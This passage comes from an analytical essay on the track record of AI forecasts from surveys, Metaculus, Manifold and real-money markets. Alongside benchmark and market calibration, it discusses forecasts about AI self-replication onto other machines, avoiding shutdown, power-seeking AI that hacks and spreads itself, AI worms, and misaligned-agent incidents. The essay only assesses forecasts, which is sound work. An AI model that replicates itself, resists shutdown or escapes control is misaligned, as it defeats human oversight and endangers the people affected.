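| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. But both overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. A simple rule of predicting no change would have been useless for AI benchmarks, but individual forecasters failed to beat it overall, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

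The most aggressive forecasts, by contrast, sometimes overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who worked on the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace it described, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Yet even this scenario underestimated revenue. Todd reports that it put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

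The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of those problems. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Todd thinks his forecasts were too slow partly because progress had sped up in 2024 and he expected it to fall back towards the older, slower trend. He also misread early benchmark scores by treating a rise from 2% to 4% like one from 10% to 12%, when it can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

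Forecasters have since raised their expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate, on a ten-level scale, how important AI would be by 2040, and asked them again about nine months later. Experts' average answer rose by 0.20 levels and superforecasters' by 0.39. If forecasters keep revising in the same direction, they are probably reacting too slowly to what they learn, though a single revision is no sign of error.

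### Scores for markets and forecasting sites

In *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (2023), three Metaculus employees replied to a claim that the site's AI forecasts were little better than chance. Metaculus had resolved 64 yes-or-no questions on AI by then. The median forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time. A second forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records and moves the result away from 50%, scored 0.182.

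Answering 50% to every question is an easy standard to beat, though. Bosse and colleagues report that about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve YES. If that was also true of the AI questions, someone who answered 30% to all of them would have scored 0.21, almost the same as the median forecast but worse than the weighted one.

The employees also simulated how the median forecasts would score if they were perfectly calibrated. The score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations, so 64 questions were too few to show whether the site was well calibrated. Metaculus did better on questions with a number or a date as the answer, where its average error was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the permitted range.

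Manifold's prices tend to be too high when a question opens. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* compares the average price of YES with how often questions resolved YES. The price was about 8 percentage points too high early on, 6 points at the midpoint and 1 point close to resolution. Markets with the most trading were no more accurate than the rest, and at earlier stages they were less accurate. These figures cover Manifold as a whole. Its best-known result on AI is the olympiad market, which stood at 45% just before AI systems reached gold. That was much closer than the forecasts from 2022, but traders had three more years of evidence.

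For real-money exchanges, the most detailed evidence comes from other subjects. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. He sorted Kalshi's contracts into sport, politics, cryptocurrency, finance, weather and entertainment. On Polymarket, technology launches fell into "Other", a category with 42.5% of the markets that he did not analyse separately. Le compared prices with outcomes by fitting this equation:

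logit(chance) = a + b × logit(price)

Here logit(x) means ln(x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds. If a is 0 and b is 1, a price of 30 cents means a 30% chance. If b is greater than 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, so contracts on unlikely events cost too much and contracts on likely ones cost too little.

Contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time in politics but only 69% in weather. Prices were also less reliable far from the deadline, with an average b of 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 more than a month before. This fits the fact that long-running markets tie up traders' money, which makes contracts on unlikely events too expensive. On Kalshi, large trades in political contracts were made at prices even closer to 50 cents than small trades were, so large bets are not necessarily well informed.

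Survey respondents usually underestimated how fast AI would improve, while traders in prediction markets on all subjects have tended to overprice unlikely events that are far off. There is too little evidence to know which tendency is stronger in markets on AI.

### Safety questions that have closed

In the table, "survey" means AI Digest's survey, which collected most of its forecasts around the start of 2025. Not all of its 421 respondents answered every question. OpenAI rated its models' dangers as low, medium, high or critical, and several questions are about whether a rating would rise during 2025.

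| Question | Where and when | Probability | People | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reports a "High" rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, January 2025 | 27% | 6 | It happened |
| The same rating rises from medium to high | Survey | 30% | Up to 421 | YES |
| Cybersecurity rating rises from low to medium | Survey | 60% | Up to 421 | YES |
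| Model autonomy rating rises from low to medium | Survey | 65% | Up to 421 | YES |
| Persuasion rating rises from medium to high | Survey | 40% | Up to 421 | Void, as OpenAI dropped the category |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic pauses all large training runs before 2026 | Metaculus question, price from Manifold, May 2025 | 12% | 57 | No such pause is known, so presumably NO |
| The first real AI safety incident happens in 2025 | Manifold's *The first real AI safety incident will occur*, April 2025 | 48% | 14 | Public copies don't show it |
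| A misaligned agent causes a serious incident in 2025 | Manifold, April 2025 | 38% | 20 for the whole list | Public copies don't show it |
| A misaligned agent causes a cybersecurity incident in 2025 | Manifold, April 2025 | 40% | 20 for the whole list | Public copies don't show it |

The three survey medians that can be scored have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. The Metaculus forecast and the price on a training pause average 0.27, but they would have averaged 0.04 and looked very accurate if OpenAI had not raised its chemical and biological rating.

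The forecasts on that rating were too low mainly because forecasters underestimated how much AI could help someone with basic training create such a weapon. Epoch AI thinks they may also have overestimated OpenAI's reluctance to report a higher danger. The higher rating and the disclosures about the Hugging Face break-in are reasons not to assume that companies will hide every embarrassing result.

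The voided question also shows a weakness of contracts based on a company's own ratings. A forecaster who correctly predicted how persuasive the models would become could still have received no score, because OpenAI changed its framework.

Traders seem to have done less well on another question about pauses. In May 2025, Manifold users gave a 16% chance that OpenAI would voluntarily pause its research on AI capabilities before 2027. OpenAI's training pauses in August and September 2026 would probably qualify, unless the rules require a complete stop. Even with that question added, the record would include only two questions about pauses.

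The Manifold prices on AI incidents would be hard to judge even if the outcomes were known. Rob Toews, a Forbes columnist, predicted the "first real AI safety incident", and the market resolves according to his verdict. One trader wrote that he would have bet the price down to 20% if the criteria had been stricter and someone other than Toews had decided the outcome. The 48% price therefore partly reflected how generously traders expected Toews to assess his own prediction.

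That trader then wrote the list of 2025 incidents, with much stricter rules. In April 2025 the list had 13 open options, ranging from 83% for a deadly crash of a self-driving vehicle with a driver present to 37% for a serious incident involving persuasion or blackmail by an AI. The 13 prices add up to about 7.3 expected events. Even if the prices were exactly right and the events were independent, any total from four to ten would be unsurprising. A complete set of outcomes could therefore reveal a very large error, but not whether an option priced at 38% should have been at 25%.

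### Did anyone predict self-replication?

The Metaculus forecast for the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication looks very accurate. In October 2025, the estimated date was May 13, 2026, and Air and colleagues published their replication experiment in May 2026.

Whether the forecast was right depends on what "capable of autonomous self-replication" means. If a copy on the same computer is enough, Pan and colleagues had already reported one in December 2024, and the estimate was about 17 months late. If the model must break into another machine and set up a copy there that can do the same, May 2026 is a reasonable date, although the question is about the model, which existed before the paper describing it. If the model must also find suitable machines on the open internet and survive attempts to remove it, nobody has demonstrated this yet.

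The middle reading best matches the definition of self-replication used here, and by that reading the forecasters deserve some credit for not underestimating the pace of progress, as most people in the surveys did. But their median was this close mostly by luck. In February 2025, the question's two forecasters put half of their probability between December 2025 and October 2027. That is a little over 2% per month, so they would have given less than a 5% chance of the event coming within a month of their median.

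Their median was then November 2026. By October 2025 there were three forecasters, and the estimate had moved to a date almost six months earlier. With so few people, one new forecast can cause such a change even if nothing has happened in AI.

A fairer test is whether the event fell within the range the forecasters gave in February 2025. It did on the middle reading, but a calibrated forecaster's range of that kind contains the answer only half the time. The result is weak evidence that they understood replication, and it would be a mistake to trust their next date to within a few months. The question can stay open until the end of 2065, so whoever resolves it may reject the May 2026 test and wait for a clearer case.

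### Questions that would change people's minds

An accurate forecast is not very useful if the answer would change nobody's mind. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find questions whose answers would help people estimate the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asked each which earlier events would most change their estimate, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

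How informative a question is depends on how likely the event is and how much it would change someone's estimate. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1%, and an event with a 20% chance would raise her estimate to 3%. If the event doesn't happen, her estimate should fall to 0.5%, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 1%. Her estimate would move by 0.8 percentage points on average. An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance that would raise her estimate to 50% would move it by only 0.1 points on average. McCaslin and colleagues use a more elaborate measure of the same idea, expressed as a percentage of the most she could learn from any question.

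Eight superforecasters then rated some of these questions and ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than every popular one. The best interview question, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and governments would respond ineffectively, scored 6.34%. The best popular question, on progress in making very advanced AI safe, scored 0.28%.

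The finding needs some caution because there were only eight raters, who were relatively sceptical of extinction and had to guess how they would react to events that hadn't happened. Most platform users also pick questions because they find them interesting, not to learn about extinction. But the difference was ninefold, and chance would produce one that big only about 2.5% of the time.

The platforms also seem to have relatively few of the kind of questions that experts find useful. Concrete harms from AI made up 20% of the topics in the interview questions but 7% of those on the platforms. One of the five highest-rated interview questions, which is partly about self-replication, asks whether, by 2050, developers will have to spend more than $5 million on disabling or destroying an AI that has started to seek power, for example by hacking, taking control of financial accounts or spreading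 itself. It scored 1.59%, nearly six times the score of the best popular question.

Even good questions may do little to settle the larger argument about AI risk. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's report on the project, found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they still disagreed so much.

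The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best would be expected to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. No single question does much better because the groups disagreed mainly about what happens after 2030, such as how soon AI will far exceed human abilities and whether society will respond well. If they had expected one event to settle their disagreement, they would mostly have been disagreeing about whether that event would happen.

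One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as replicating by itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would change their minds. The worried group would become less worried if years of progress passed without such a finding. The 2026 experiments cover the replication part, though copying a model onto prepared machines provides little evidence that it could avoid shutdown.

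If those experiments raised a sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, it would be ten times higher, but she would have closed only 0.9 percentage points of the gap. A market on replication can therefore be informative without doing much to settle arguments about extinction.

### Reading a price without a track record

Suppose a contract on an AI worm costs 10 cents and has more than a month to run. No similar contract has ever resolved YES, so there is no record to correct the price with. A reader could make a rough estimate using Le's corrections for other subjects, setting a to 0 for simplicity. With the correction for Kalshi's political contracts that far from resolution, where b is 1.73, the chance of a YES would be about 2%. It would be about 5% with the correction for cryptocurrency contracts and about 11% with the one for entertainment. Le left out contracts cheaper than 5 cents, so even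 this rough estimate isn't available for them.

The survey record is a reason not to simply choose the lowest figure, because traders who underestimate how fast AI is improving will also underestimate how soon a worm becomes possible. But the surveys mostly measured progress on benchmarks. A worm also requires somebody to release it or a model to escape, and the market resolves YES only if investigators prove what happened. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to their views on extinction, so someone who predicts benchmark scores very well may be no better than others at predicting incidents.

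A track record would also take a long time to build. Suppose 20 independent incident questions, each priced at 10 cents, all resolved NO. If the true chance of each incident was 10%, that would still happen 12% of the time. The chance of every question resolving NO would fall below 5% only with 29 or more questions. Since AI incidents are likely to have common causes, the number needed would be higher.

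A 10-cent price shows that traders probably don't expect a YES, especially if the market is liquid, since anyone who did would find the contract very cheap. It doesn't show that the traders are well informed, and it is too imprecise to separate a 3% chance from a 12% one.

Changes in the price may be easier to interpret than its level, because a constant bias cannot explain a sudden rise. If an active market went from 10 to 25 cents in two days and nobody had clarified the rules, a security team would have good reason to find out who was buying and whether there had been new reports of infected machines.
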